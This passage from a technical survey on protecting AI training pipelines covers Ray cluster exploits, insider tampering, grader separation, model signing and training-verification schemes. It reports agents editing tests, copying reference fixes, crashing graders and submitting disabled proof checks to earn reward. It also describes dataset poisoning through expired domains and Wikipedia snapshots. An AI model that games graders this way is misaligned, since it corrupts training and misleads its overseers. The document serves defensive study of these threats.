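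It is less clear whether anyone altered a model. HITB's *Thousands of servers hacked in ongoing attack targeting Ray AI framework* (2024), which reposts an article from the news site Ars Technica, states that the attacks "have led to the tampering of AI models". OECD's *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024) makes the same claim but refers to the Ars Technica article, so it is not independent confirmation. Oligo's own report describes what an attacker "could" do to a model's integrity or accuracy but gives no example of a changed model. Lumelsky and Elbaz found model files that attackers could have stolen, but they don't report an altered one either.

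The attackers had enough access to change models, but none of these reports identifies a model that they changed. That isn't strong evidence that they left every model alone, because Oligo worked largely from job histories, running processes and the attackers' scripts, where a mining program is much easier to spot than a few edited labels. However, the attackers' motive suggests that they didn't tamper with models. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals seeking money off their list of likely attackers, because tampering with a model earns little compared with theft or ransomware.

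### Ray's shared token

Anyscale added built-in authentication to the open-source version of Ray in November 2025. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) explains that the operator sets one secret token for the whole cluster, and Ray drops any request without it. Saglam wrote that the feature would be on by default, but in version 2.52.0 it was off by default. *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (OSV, 2025) lists this default as a critical flaw, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

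According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns on token authentication by default for local clusters, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. If an operator starts a cluster's main machine by hand without a token, version 2.59 prints a warning and starts the cluster without authentication, while version 2.61 refuses to start. An operator can still switch authentication off, but only deliberately.

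Every machine and user of the cluster holds the same token, so Ray can use it to keep outsiders out but not to let the grader submit one kind of job and an engineer another. According to Ray's documentation, the token never expires, sits in a plain-text file by default and crosses the network unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. Any program that runs under the same user account can read the file, so if the agent's code runs under that account on a worker machine, the agent can submit jobs to the rest of the cluster.

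Ray also works with role-based access control in Kubernetes, a system for running programs on clusters. Role-based access control ties permissions to separate accounts, which helps administrators limit who may submit jobs. But anyone who may submit a job can run any code, so the files that the job can reach need their own access rules.

In August 2026, attackers were reported to be exploiting a different flaw in Ray, CVE-2025-62593. On August 17, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added it to its list of exploited flaws and gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix it. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, describes an attack on a developer who runs Ray on a laptop, where only programs on that laptop should be able to reach it. Ray tried to block web pages by refusing requests whose sender described itself with text beginning "Mozilla", as browsers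 do, but a page in Firefox or Safari can change that text. A malicious page does this and also changes the network address behind its own domain name, so that the browser treats the laptop's copy of Ray as part of the same website. The developer only has to visit the page, or see a malicious advertisement, for the attacker to run commands on the laptop.

Version 2.52.0 had fixed this flaw nine months earlier, so only people who hadn't upgraded were at risk. Saglam names no victims and mentions no altered models, but developers' laptops are good targets for tampering because they often hold credentials for changing code and data. The token also stops this attack, because the malicious page can't read it. Isolating the network isn't enough, because the request comes from the developer's own browser.

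### The ByteDance intern

The person accused of tampering is sometimes an insider. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training. The company said the intern worked on its commercial technology team and disrupted one of that team's research projects, but did not affect commercial products or the company's large language models.

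People had claimed online that the intern disrupted more than 8,000 processors and cost the company tens of millions of dollars, figures ByteDance called seriously exaggerated. Detailed accounts of the method came from anonymous posts. In November 2024, Chinese media reported that ByteDance had sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The company alleged that he had tampered with code, which is one party's claim rather than a court finding.

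ByteDance's statement did not include what permissions the intern held, so it is unclear from this case whether tighter permissions would have prevented the interference. If the company's account is right, the case is still a real example of the insider threat.

### When the authorized writer is the attacker

An engineer with permission to change the grader can add a few lines that award extra reward whenever an answer contains a certain phrase. If a colleague approves the change, the merge program installs it and the grader sends authenticated rewards, all without anyone breaking a rule in the table. The colleague may have colluded with the engineer or may have missed the purpose of the lines.

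Banerjee and Aarne worry about both junior and senior staff. Junior researchers and engineers work directly on the data, the training code and the weights. Executives may have authority to override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence the reviews meant to check them. An approval rule therefore offers little protection against a chief executive who can waive it.

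They propose that several people authorize every dataset change, data filter update and model release. Someone independent should also verify that the released model matches the approved checkpoint, and logs should record who approved the release and what testing was done. For filters, they suggest dividing the work among teams so that no insider understands the whole process, and planting known malicious samples to see whether the filter still catches them. Those samples could expose a filter that an authorized engineer had secretly weakened, but only if the engineer couldn't recognize them.

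They concede that many of their measures impose "significant productivity taxes", which keep companies from adopting them. Dividing the filter teams may also produce worse filters, and it concentrates power in the few people who know how the whole process works. They call for research into versions that would burden developers less, and for stronger programs against insider threats.

The time lost to second approvals depends mostly on how often people need them. A researcher who changes training settings ten times a day and waits half an hour each time loses five hours. A developer could avoid most of that delay by requiring approval only for runs that lead to a released model and letting small experiments run without it on copies of the data. The release procedure would then have to reject checkpoints from the experiments, because promoting one would bring every unreviewed change into the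 product.

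## Separating a learning agent from its grader

An approval rule restrains engineers, but the learning agent also writes to the training system. A coding agent edits files, installs software and starts programs, sometimes on the same machine that will later grade its work. If one of those actions raises the score without completing the task, the optimizer makes that action more likely, just as it would a correct answer, so the agent can learn to tamper with its reward without any intruder being involved.

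Suppose the agent in the earlier row of five squares has an extra action in the leftmost square that leaves it in place and writes +1 into its own reward record. Going right from that square is worth 0.385. If the table's entry for the new action starts at 0 and the agent tries it once, the entry becomes 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.385), or 1.21, about three times the value of going right. The agent therefore only has to find this action once while exploring. Repeating it forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10.

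In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured several such shortcuts while building a system that trains coding agents to fix bugs in software projects. Before they added defences, agents edited the test files in 2.4 to 19.4% of cases. Agents read the project's saved history, which can contain the fix, in 4.6 to 20.5% of cases and downloaded the reference solution in 1.9%. Only editing the tests changes the grader, but an agent that copies the fix still earns a reward for work it did not do.

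### Removing the incentive

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the learner's incentive with causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show what affects what. Write $S_t$ for the state of the world at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ for the grader's code and settings at that step. A standard learner chooses its actions to maximize the expected value of

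$$\sum_t \gamma^t R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

If the agent's actions can change $\Theta_t$, the graph has a path from the action through the grader to the reward, so tampering can be a way to get a higher reward. Another path runs through the grader's inputs, such as a file or a camera image, which the agent can falsify without changing the grader's code.

To remove the incentive to change the grader, Everitt and colleagues propose that the agent score its plans with the grader as it stands when the agent makes them. At step $k$ it would maximize

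$$\sum_{t \ge k} \gamma^{\,t-k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

A plan to rewrite the grader then gets no reward from the rewritten version. In the row of squares, the current grader gives −0.1 for each step the agent spends rewriting it, so the agent gets more reward by walking to the goal.

This proposal assumes the agent chooses actions by predicting their results and scoring the predictions with a copy of the current grader. The Q-learner doesn't work that way, and neither do language models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, because their optimizers use whatever rewards arrive. The proposal can also give an agent a reason to resist a legitimate correction to the grader, because the agent would act on different goals afterward. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent avoids this by planning as if the grader will never change.

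Scoring plans with the current grader does not help against falsified inputs, because an unaltered grader will give a high score to a convincing fake. One proposed solution is to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has covered a camera with a picture of a clean room may still believe that the room is dirty. But this would require a reliable way to read those beliefs, which developers don't have for large neural networks.

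Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, start from the assumption that the agent can influence all of its feedback. Their solution is to ask for feedback on a different action from the one the agent carries out. In state $s$ the agent carries out action $a$. The system independently draws another action $b$ from the same policy and asks a supervisor how good $b$ would be. If the honest answer is $A(s,b)$ and the agent's tampering adds $\delta(s,a)$ to it, the optimizer changes the weights in the direction

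$$\left(A(s,b) + \delta(s,a)\right)\nabla \log \pi(b \mid s)$$

Here $\pi(b \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks $b$, and $\nabla \log \pi(b \mid s)$ is the direction that makes $b$ more likely. Because the system draws $a$ and $b$ independently, the average effect of the tampering is

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta(s,a)] \cdot \mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(b \mid s)] = 0$$

The second average is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to one, so they cannot all rise together. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between working and tampering, and tampering adds 1 to the feedback. In ordinary training, tampering always gets the credit for that extra 1. With decoupled approval, each action gets the credit half the time, so on average the extra 1 makes neither action more likely.

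The method fails if the size of the tampering can depend on $b$. An agent that could raise the feedback only when the supervisor was judging a tampering action would still learn to tamper. The supervisor also has to judge the long-term merit of an action without seeing the agent carry it out. Uesato and colleagues found that the method worked in simulated 3D environments where tampering was possible. A coding agent is harder to judge this way, because the grader normally has to run the finished program to test whether it works. Developers of coding agents mostly try to block the agent's access to the grader instead.

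### Grading in a fresh environment

Grader separation means that the agent works in one environment and the grader runs in another. For a coding agent, each attempt has five steps:

1. The training system gives the agent a disposable environment, usually a container (an isolated set of files and programs on a shared machine). It holds the task but not the grader.
2. When the agent finishes or runs out of time, the system stops every program in that environment, so nothing the agent started can interfere with the grading.
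3. The system copies out only the files on a list of declared outputs, such as the program that the task asked for. Everything else stays behind, including any tools that the agent replaced.
4. The system starts a fresh environment from a clean image, adds the grader's code and the copied files, and runs the grader.
5. A program outside both environments reads the result and writes the reward record, using an account that the agent can't reach. The system then deletes both environments.

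*Train What You Deploy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that grades some tasks in a fresh environment and others in the agent's own. For tasks in software repositories, the system applies the agent's changes to a second, fresh environment and runs the tests there. For command-line tasks, it puts a hidden checker into the agent's environment after the agent exits, runs it and deletes it. Li and colleagues argue that the agent can't train against a checker it never observes. However, the agent has full administrator rights in command-line tasks, so it could alter the tools the checker relies on without seeing the checker. Running the checker in a fresh environment would discard those alterations.

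The list of declared outputs is harder to get right than the fresh environment. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) generate the list automatically. They run a known correct solution in a throwaway container, record which files it changes, and add any files the tests refer to. The result is deliberately broad and usually includes the whole working directory.

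If the list of files to copy is too broad, tampered files get through with the real work. In one task, the agent had to repair a calculation in an astronomy library. Copying the whole directory allowed the agent's own test files to replace the genuine ones, so a later fix to the task cut the list to the one file that contained the calculation. Too narrow a list, however, makes honest agents fail. In a task to produce an image classifier, a shortened list worked with all 11 known solutions but failed a new, honest one that depended on an unlisted file.

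Separation also doesn't stop an agent from looking up the answer while it works. Du and colleagues therefore hide the project's history until the agent has finished, and control the agent's network access from a separate program that it has no permission to change.

### How well separation works

To find out how many graders are vulnerable, Zeng and colleagues audited 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks (standard task sets) for testing agents at a command line. They told three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to pass the grader without doing the task, and did not show them the grader's source code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%, in a total of 3,632 attempts. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they succeeded on 47 of 89 tasks. A language model classified which passing attempts were attacks, and the researchers found no false positives when they checked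 its classifications by hand for the first 49 vulnerable tasks. The audit measures how many tasks agents can cheat on when told to, so it doesn't estimate how often they cheat unprompted.

The main experiment tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and two newer models on 102 Terminal Bench tasks with known honest solutions. Each task had three versions: the original, one with a separate grader, and one that also had its remaining weaknesses repaired. Each model made three attempts per task under each of four conditions. It either solved the task honestly or attacked the grader with no help, with a list of eight published exploits, or with the grader's source code. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on the original, separated and repaired versions, in that order.

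| Model | Honest solving | Attack, no help | Attack, published exploits | Attack, source visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1 → 94.4 → 91.2 | 69.9 → 30.1 → 12.1 | 95.4 → 18.3 → 5.2 | 99.3 → 96.1 → 63.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5 → 91.2 → 92.5 | 43.5 → 19.9 → 7.8 | 88.2 → 3.9 → 2.3 | 82.4 → 89.9 → 49.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7 → 81.4 → 79.1 | 23.2 → 19.9 → 8.2 | 23.2 → 3.3 → 1.0 | 83.3 → 78.4 → 40.2 |

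Separation was most effective against the published exploits, because most of them replace a program that the grader will run, and a fresh environment has its own copy of that program. Separation did almost nothing against models that could read the grader's source, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often afterwards. Separation does not change which outputs the grader accepts, so a model that knows what the grader checks can still write an incorrect output that passes.

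The repairs came from a loop in which one model attacked the grader, whose source code it could read, and another patched the weaknesses it found. Each patch had to pass a review, and the patched grader had to accept the known honest solutions. A new agent then had to solve the task honestly. The loop used GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than those in the table. Each task took up to 15 rounds and cost about $1.45, not counting some of the review and judging.

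Without the checks on each patch, Claude Opus 5's attack success rate with the source visible fell further, to 57.5%, but its honest solve rate dropped to 71.2%. The repair model had secured the graders partly by making them reject good work. Collecting up to 15 attacks first and then making a single checked repair left the attack success rate at 83.3%. Repeated rounds did better because each patch opened or left other routes of attack. The gains slowed, with the rate at 76.8% after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen.

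Results on other benchmarks varied. On 155 tasks from SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks, Claude Opus 5's success rate without help fell from 90.1% to 62.8% after separation and to 35.1% after repair. KernelBench asks agents to write fast programs for graphics processors, so the grader has to run and time each submission. Zeng and colleagues moved the timing into a separate process, and the same model's success rate without help fell from 93.1% to 3.1%, then to zero after repair. The model still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts on the repaired version when the source was visible. In one task, the submission gave correct results while the grader checked them and empty results while it measured speed.

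All of these rates are for models told to attack, so an agent that is only trying to solve its tasks should cheat less often. But each model in the experiment had three attempts, and a training run may give an agent thousands at similar tasks. Over a long run, the agent could probably learn from its rewards part of what the grader's source code would have shown it. The 12.1% figure may therefore be too low for an agent in training, even if the source stays secret. Zeng and colleagues did not train any models on the repaired tasks, so they did not measure this effect.

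On the repaired version, Claude Opus 5's successful attacks without help came from only 18 of the 102 tasks, so a developer who ran the same test before training could drop those tasks. But with the source visible, the model succeeded at least once on 73 tasks, and dropping that many would leave little to train on.

### What a separate grader leaves open

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) divides the integrity of a score into seven dimensions, each defined by a boundary that has to hold between the agent's work and its reward.

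| Dimension | What has to hold | Does a separate grader help? |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent can't see hidden tests or answers | Mostly |
| Authority | The agent can't change anything that belongs to the grader | Mostly |
| Handoff | Only declared outputs reach the grader | Mostly |
| Reward source | The score comes from the grader's own output | Mostly |
| Failure handling | A crash, a timeout or a malformed result doesn't count as a pass | No |
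| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files reveal nothing protected and don't affect later runs | Partly |
| Meaning | Passing the test means that the agent did the task as intended | No |

They based the last column on a collection of recorded agent runs. From more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks, they kept those with a fixed version of the task and complete records, and people then labelled each one. Of the 456 labelled runs, 314 (69%) contained reward hacking, their term for raising the score by exploiting the grading process instead of solving the task. This is not a general rate, because the runs were selected, some involved an agent that had been prompted to cheat, and 383 of the 456 came from a single benchmark, Terminal-Bench 3.

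The agents in this collection usually did some legitimate work before trying to cheat. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. The weakness they exploited was typically in the task's files before the run began, most often because the agent could write to something the grader would later rely on.

Zheng and colleagues then worked out which routes each security measure, used alone, would have closed in the 178 tasks on which agents had cheated. A separate grader environment would have removed the exposure in 82 to 95% of the affected tasks on each of the first four dimensions. Running the agent without administrator rights would have removed about half of the exposure on the first two dimensions, and making task files read-only would have removed a third on the second. Blocking the network would have removed only 2%, because most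 of the exploits were local.

These figures are much more favourable than those of Zeng and colleagues, who found that Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 30.1% of attempts after separation. The two studies used different tasks, measures and methods. Zheng and colleagues asked whether a measure would have closed a route that an agent had already used, without letting the agent look for another one. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, the models attacked the separated version afresh and could look for new routes.

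None of the measures affected failure handling. Suppose a malformed submission crashes the grader, and the surrounding program records a crash as a pass. Isolating the grader on another machine restricts who can reach it but doesn't change how the program interprets a crash, so the agent can still earn a reward by causing one.

Isolating the grader does not fix a test that misses the task's intent. In one Terminal-Bench 3 task, the agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. It found the hidden answers in a public copy of the task, converted them into the right format and received the full reward from an isolated grader. The grader checked only whether the final groups matched the correct ones. Blocking the network would have stopped this agent, but the test would still accept copied groups.

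In another task, the agent had to write a proof of a theorem that a program could check. It submitted a false proof with a setting that turned off the check. The isolated grader rebuilt the submission from scratch, applied the setting and awarded full marks. The list of declared outputs did not prevent this, because the setting was inside the file the agent was supposed to submit.

Some grader faults are not caused by the agent. Du and colleagues reported a 2.5% incidence of a fault in which the grader itself applied the reference solution, so the reward did not depend on the agent's work. They removed the affected tasks from training.

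### Telling honest runs from dishonest ones

A task with a weak grader can still produce honest runs, so discarding every run would waste good training data. Zheng and colleagues' system, also called BenchShield, tries to separate honest runs from dishonest ones. It records events at the boundaries in the table, including which files crossed to the grader and where the score came from. Language models then review ambiguous events, such as the download of a file that could be a legitimate source or an answer key.

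To test it, they chose 60 tasks for which the task's files alone were not enough to tell whether an agent had cheated. For each task they planned a run of the official solution, an honest run by an agent on a task with a known weakness, and a replay of a recorded exploit. Of these 180 runs, 144 were possible.

| Type of run | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official solution | 34 | 0 | 0 |
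| Honest run, weak task | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Replayed exploit | 50 | 2 | 8 |

The reported accuracy of 96% covers only the 126 runs that received a verdict. If a missing verdict counts as an error, accuracy is 84%. BenchShield never certified an exploit as a clean run. In the two wrong verdicts on exploits, it flagged the task's weakness but not the agent's use of it. A language model given only the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome reached 36%, so the records from outside the agent's environment made a large difference. But the exploits were replays of known ones, and during training an agent might learn new ones that are harder to recognize.

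BenchShield can also search a task's files for weaknesses before any agent runs. Over five scans per task, it found 77 to 100% of the complete exploit routes in the collection, depending on the benchmark, compared with 23 to 94% for an earlier scanner, BenchJack. A single scan found 66 to 95% on average. Fixing a weakness at this stage is better than detecting its use later, because no false reward reaches the optimizer.

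During a run, BenchShield can block a forbidden step before the grader starts or before the reward goes out. Its rule-based part takes less than two minutes per run and needs no language model, so a developer could apply it to every attempt. The full review costs $5 to $10 per run, so reviewing 100,000 training attempts would cost at least $500,000. A developer who reviewed only a sample would let most cases like the copied billing groups reach the optimizer.

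## Signed data and models, and proofs of how training ran

A separate grader protects a reward only while calculating it. The reward then goes into a file, which the optimizer may not read for hours. Training data and checkpoints also sit in files most of the time, and anyone who can write to the disk, or to the server a file is copied from, can change them before the next run reads them.

### A signed list of hashes

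Suppose the reward store starts a new file every hour, and the reward for run 7, episode 412, step 3 is in file 20. The store can fix the contents of its files in three steps:

1. When a file is complete, compute its SHA-256 hash.
2. Write a list with the name and hash of every file, together with the run and a version number.
3. Send the list to another machine, which holds the private key and signs it.

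Before training, the optimizer's machine checks the signature on the list of file hashes, hashes each file again and compares the results with the list. If someone has changed −0.1 to +0.1 in file 20, the hash of that file no longer matches the list, and editing the list makes its signature invalid. The hashes of 10,000 files take up only about 320 kilobytes. Separate hashes show which file changed, so the developer can restore that one from a backup.

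The signer has to sign the list before any tampering happens. A program that hashes the files on disk every night and signs the result would also sign the hashes of any altered files. An old list also remains valid, so an attacker could restore last month's files along with their signed list. To prevent this, the optimizer's machine should request a specific version.

### Datasets made of links

Many public image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, without the images, because distributing the images would raise storage, privacy and copyright problems. Each user downloads the images later, sometimes years after the maintainer compiled the list.

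Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker can exploit this gap. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. At 2023 prices, less than $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of the images in each of ten datasets. That is about 40,000 of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M.

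The attack needs far fewer images. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. They kept the original captions, since a real attacker could not change them. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a chosen image the wrong label. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as indecent worked more than 90% of the time.

They also bought expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs of a real attack in two of the datasets and found none.

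Hashes stop this attack completely if the maintainer publishes a hash of each image as first collected and the downloader discards every image that doesn't match. However, this can discard much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the hashes would therefore discard 62% of the available images, most of which had probably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of them, but attackers can design poisoned images that produce the expected perceptual hash.

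The hashes also have to cover the right content, and someone has to check them. One release of the LAION data included hashes of the web addresses and captions, which could not reveal changes to the images. Two older datasets of faces did include image hashes, but nearly all the download programs did not check them. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets published hashes of their images, and the most popular download program added an option to check them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

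A hash does not help if the content was already bad when the maintainer collected it. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and its software copies the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a malicious edit shortly before the software reaches an article. Moderators may revert the edit within minutes, but the snapshot keeps it, and a signed hash of the snapshot would certify the poisoned text. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way, ignoring limits such as bans on the attacker's accounts. They propose delaying each snapshot's release so that Wikipedia can apply the moderators' corrections first. A one-day delay would remove about 90% of the malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay.

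### Checking a model before loading it

The same kind of signed list works for a finished model. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The list covers every file in the model, including the weights, settings and tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. The signature is in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. A developer can sign with a company certificate or a plain key, or use Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to the signer's online account. With Sigstore there is no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the account can sign as its owner.

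The user should check the model in this order:

1. Decide whose signature to expect, for example the company that trained the model.
2. Check that this signer signed the list.
3. Copy the model to a disk that nobody else can write to, and hash every file in the copy.
4. Compare the hashes with the list, and reject the model if a file differs, is missing or isn't on the list.
5. Load the copy.

The first step matters because an attacker can also sign a model, and the signature will be valid for the attacker's name. The copy prevents someone from swapping a file on a shared drive between the check and the load. Loading comes last because files in some model formats can run code as soon as a program opens them.

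Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a free tool that signs and verifies models. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) adds that Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, supports the standard.

Most models are not on those two sites. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* notes that Hugging Face alone hosts more than 2 million, and that many public repositories offer little cryptographic evidence of where a model came from. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA have advised companies to check a model's signature before testing its behaviour, and to record an unsigned model as an open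 risk. Testing alone is a poor substitute for checking the signature, as an example in the same article shows. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in a popular model from Alibaba. When the model ran as a coding agent and encountered the trigger, it handed over the project's credentials. A tester who didn't know the trigger would be unlikely to find the backdoor.

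For unsigned models, Cisco's toolkit is a partial fallback that compares two models' weights to work out whether one descends from the other. It was right on 107 of 111 test pairs. The toolkit can expose a model sold under a false name, but it can't show that a model hasn't been tampered with, because Cisco designed it to recognize modified copies, which include backdoored ones, as relatives of the original.

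### The signed file and the file people run

A signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that nobody tampered with the training. If an attacker changed a reward from −0.1 to +0.1 before the optimizer read it, the developer would sign the resulting checkpoint as usual, and it would pass every check in the list above.

Many people also run a different file from the one the developer signed. Full-size models are too large for most home computers, so volunteers and companies publish quantized versions, which store each weight with fewer bits. The publisher can sign the quantized version too, but a dishonest publisher can sign one with a backdoor. Somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare the hashes to check that the quantized version was made from the signed model without other changes.

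Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face. None included everything an outsider would need to repeat the conversion exactly. None listed the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings, and the file format has no field for them. Only 19 listed the version of the conversion software used.

Liu and Tsai then tried to repeat the conversion for four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After they worked out two missing details (the precision used for each part of the model and one arithmetic setting), 7 of 8 files matched bit for bit on one common type of processor and 5 of 8 on another.

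The arithmetic setting controls how the processor rounds. Many processors can multiply and add in a single operation, which rounds once instead of twice, so the last digit of the result may differ. The conversion software uses such results to choose a scale for each block of weights, and a tiny difference can change which scale it chooses. One non-default compiler setting made the output identical on every platform that Liu and Tsai tested, and made the model only 0.06% worse at predicting text.

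When honest machines produce different outputs, a verifier has to accept small differences, and an attacker can hide changes among them. Liu and Tsai found that tampering spread evenly over as many as 0.2% of the weights could pass as normal variation, and that their statistical test missed a change aimed at particular words. They therefore recommend relying on exact repetition, with a signed record of every input and setting.

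### Why a training run has no hash to match

A finished model has one correct hash, which the developer can publish. During training the weights change at every step, so, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, there is no stable reference hash to check them against. A developer can still detect a swapped checkpoint file by hashing each checkpoint when saving it and checking the hash before resuming from it. But the developer can't use the hash to check the training steps that produced the checkpoint.

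Anyone who repeats the whole run will usually get different weights even if nobody cheated. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers affects the result. In the 32-bit format that stores the rewards, numbers close to 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million again:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0 \qquad\quad (100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

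A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can depend on which part of the chip finishes first. The order affects rounding, so the last digit of the sum can differ between runs. These differences feed into the next step and can grow over the rest of the run. A verifier therefore can't compare hashes and has to decide how much difference to tolerate.

Developers can make training deterministic by forcing operations to run in the same order every time, which usually slows training, and by repeating the run on identical hardware and software. Banerjee and Aarne call for more research into this because outsiders could then audit a run exactly. They also consider storing the weights, the data batch and the optimizer's state at every step, but expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. For a hypothetical model with 70 billion weights of two bytes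 each, one copy of the weights takes 140 gigabytes, and keeping a copy from each of 100,000 steps would take 14 million gigabytes.

### Proof-of-Learning

A cheaper approach is to save the weights only now and then and repeat a sample of the stretches in between. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, developed it for two situations: a company that wants to prove it trained a model that someone else claims, and a developer who pays strangers to do part of the training. It has five steps:

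1. The trainer saves the weights every $k$ steps and logs which data went into each batch, a hash of that data, and settings such as the learning rate.
2. The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. They should either look like random numbers drawn in the way the trainer claims or come with a proof of their own.
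4. For each epoch (one pass through the training data), the verifier finds the $Q$ stretches over which the weights moved furthest.
5. The verifier loads the saved weights $W_t$ at the start of each of these stretches, repeats the $k$ steps with the logged data and obtains $W'_{t+k}$. The stretch passes if the result is close enough to the saved weights:

$$d(W'_{t+k},\, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights, and $\delta$ is the tolerance. The tolerance has to be large enough to allow for differences that arise between machines even when no one has cheated, so the verifier needs to calibrate it for the model and the hardware.

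With the made-up model above and $k = 100$, the trainer would store 1,000 copies of the weights, or 140,000 gigabytes. If the 100,000 steps make up ten epochs and the verifier checks five stretches in each, the verifier repeats 5,000 steps, or 5% of the training. In a very large training run, even 5% is a lot of computation, and the verifier also needs access to the data and hardware similar to the trainer's.

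Suppose the log contains the true reward of −0.1 but the optimizer received +0.1. In the small Q-learner from the row of squares, repeating the step gives 0.247, but the saved table has 0.427, so the mismatch is easy to notice. In a large network, one reward among thousands in a batch moves the weights only slightly, so the difference could fall within the tolerance. If an attacker changed the reward before the trainer logged it, the verifier would repeat the step with +0.1 and get a perfect match.

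Jia and colleagues check the stretches of training where the weights change most, because a forger who skips most of the work has to make big jumps. Someone who wants to plant a backdoor can instead spread it over many small updates, which the verifier will rarely select.

Researchers have forged logs that pass the check with less work than honest training, according to Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) in *SciCheck*. Jia and colleagues had argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as training the model, because it is hard to run training backwards from the final weights. A forger can avoid this by inventing a series of checkpoints that ends at the stolen model, then adjusting the training examples until each batch moves the weights from one invented checkpoint to the next, to within the tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes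 attacks of this kind. Someone who had trained a model with a backdoor could use the same method to produce a clean-looking history for it. A signed list of hashes for the dataset, made before training, would make this harder because the forger could no longer adjust the examples, although they could still choose which ones went into each batch.

### SciCheck

Nguyen and colleagues adapted the idea to science, where one researcher trains a model and another, the verifier, has to judge whether the training was genuine. Before training, the researcher publishes the dataset, the network design and the settings. After each epoch, the researcher publishes a single hash covering all of that epoch's checkpoints (a Merkle root, which the next section explains). The verifier then picks random stretches of 50 steps to check, so the researcher can't know in advance which ones to do honestly. After that,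 the researcher can delete the other checkpoints, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

The verifier divides the error in each repeated stretch of training by the distance the weights moved. A perfect match gives 0, and a stretch that the researcher never computed gives 1. The verifier also checks for unusual statistics in the gradients, the corrections that the optimizer calculates at each step. It trains a reference model to learn what normal statistics look like.

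Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck on 1,620 training runs of three types of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The cheating researchers in the test either reversed the sign of part of each gradient, trained on false labels, or stopped training early and made up the rest of the log. SciCheck rejected every run with reversed gradients or false labels. It also rejected 4.4% of the honest runs for the type of network that sorted photos of cats and dogs, but none for the other two types.

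The verifier caught the false labels because it repeated the training steps with the published dataset, in which the labels were correct. If someone had altered the labels before publication, the repeated steps would have matched the original run, and the verifier would not have detected the change.

The made-up logs were harder to catch. If a share $s$ of the run is fake and the verifier repeats $k$ random stretches, the chance that all of them are genuine is at most $(1-s)^k$. The experiments used $k = 10$:

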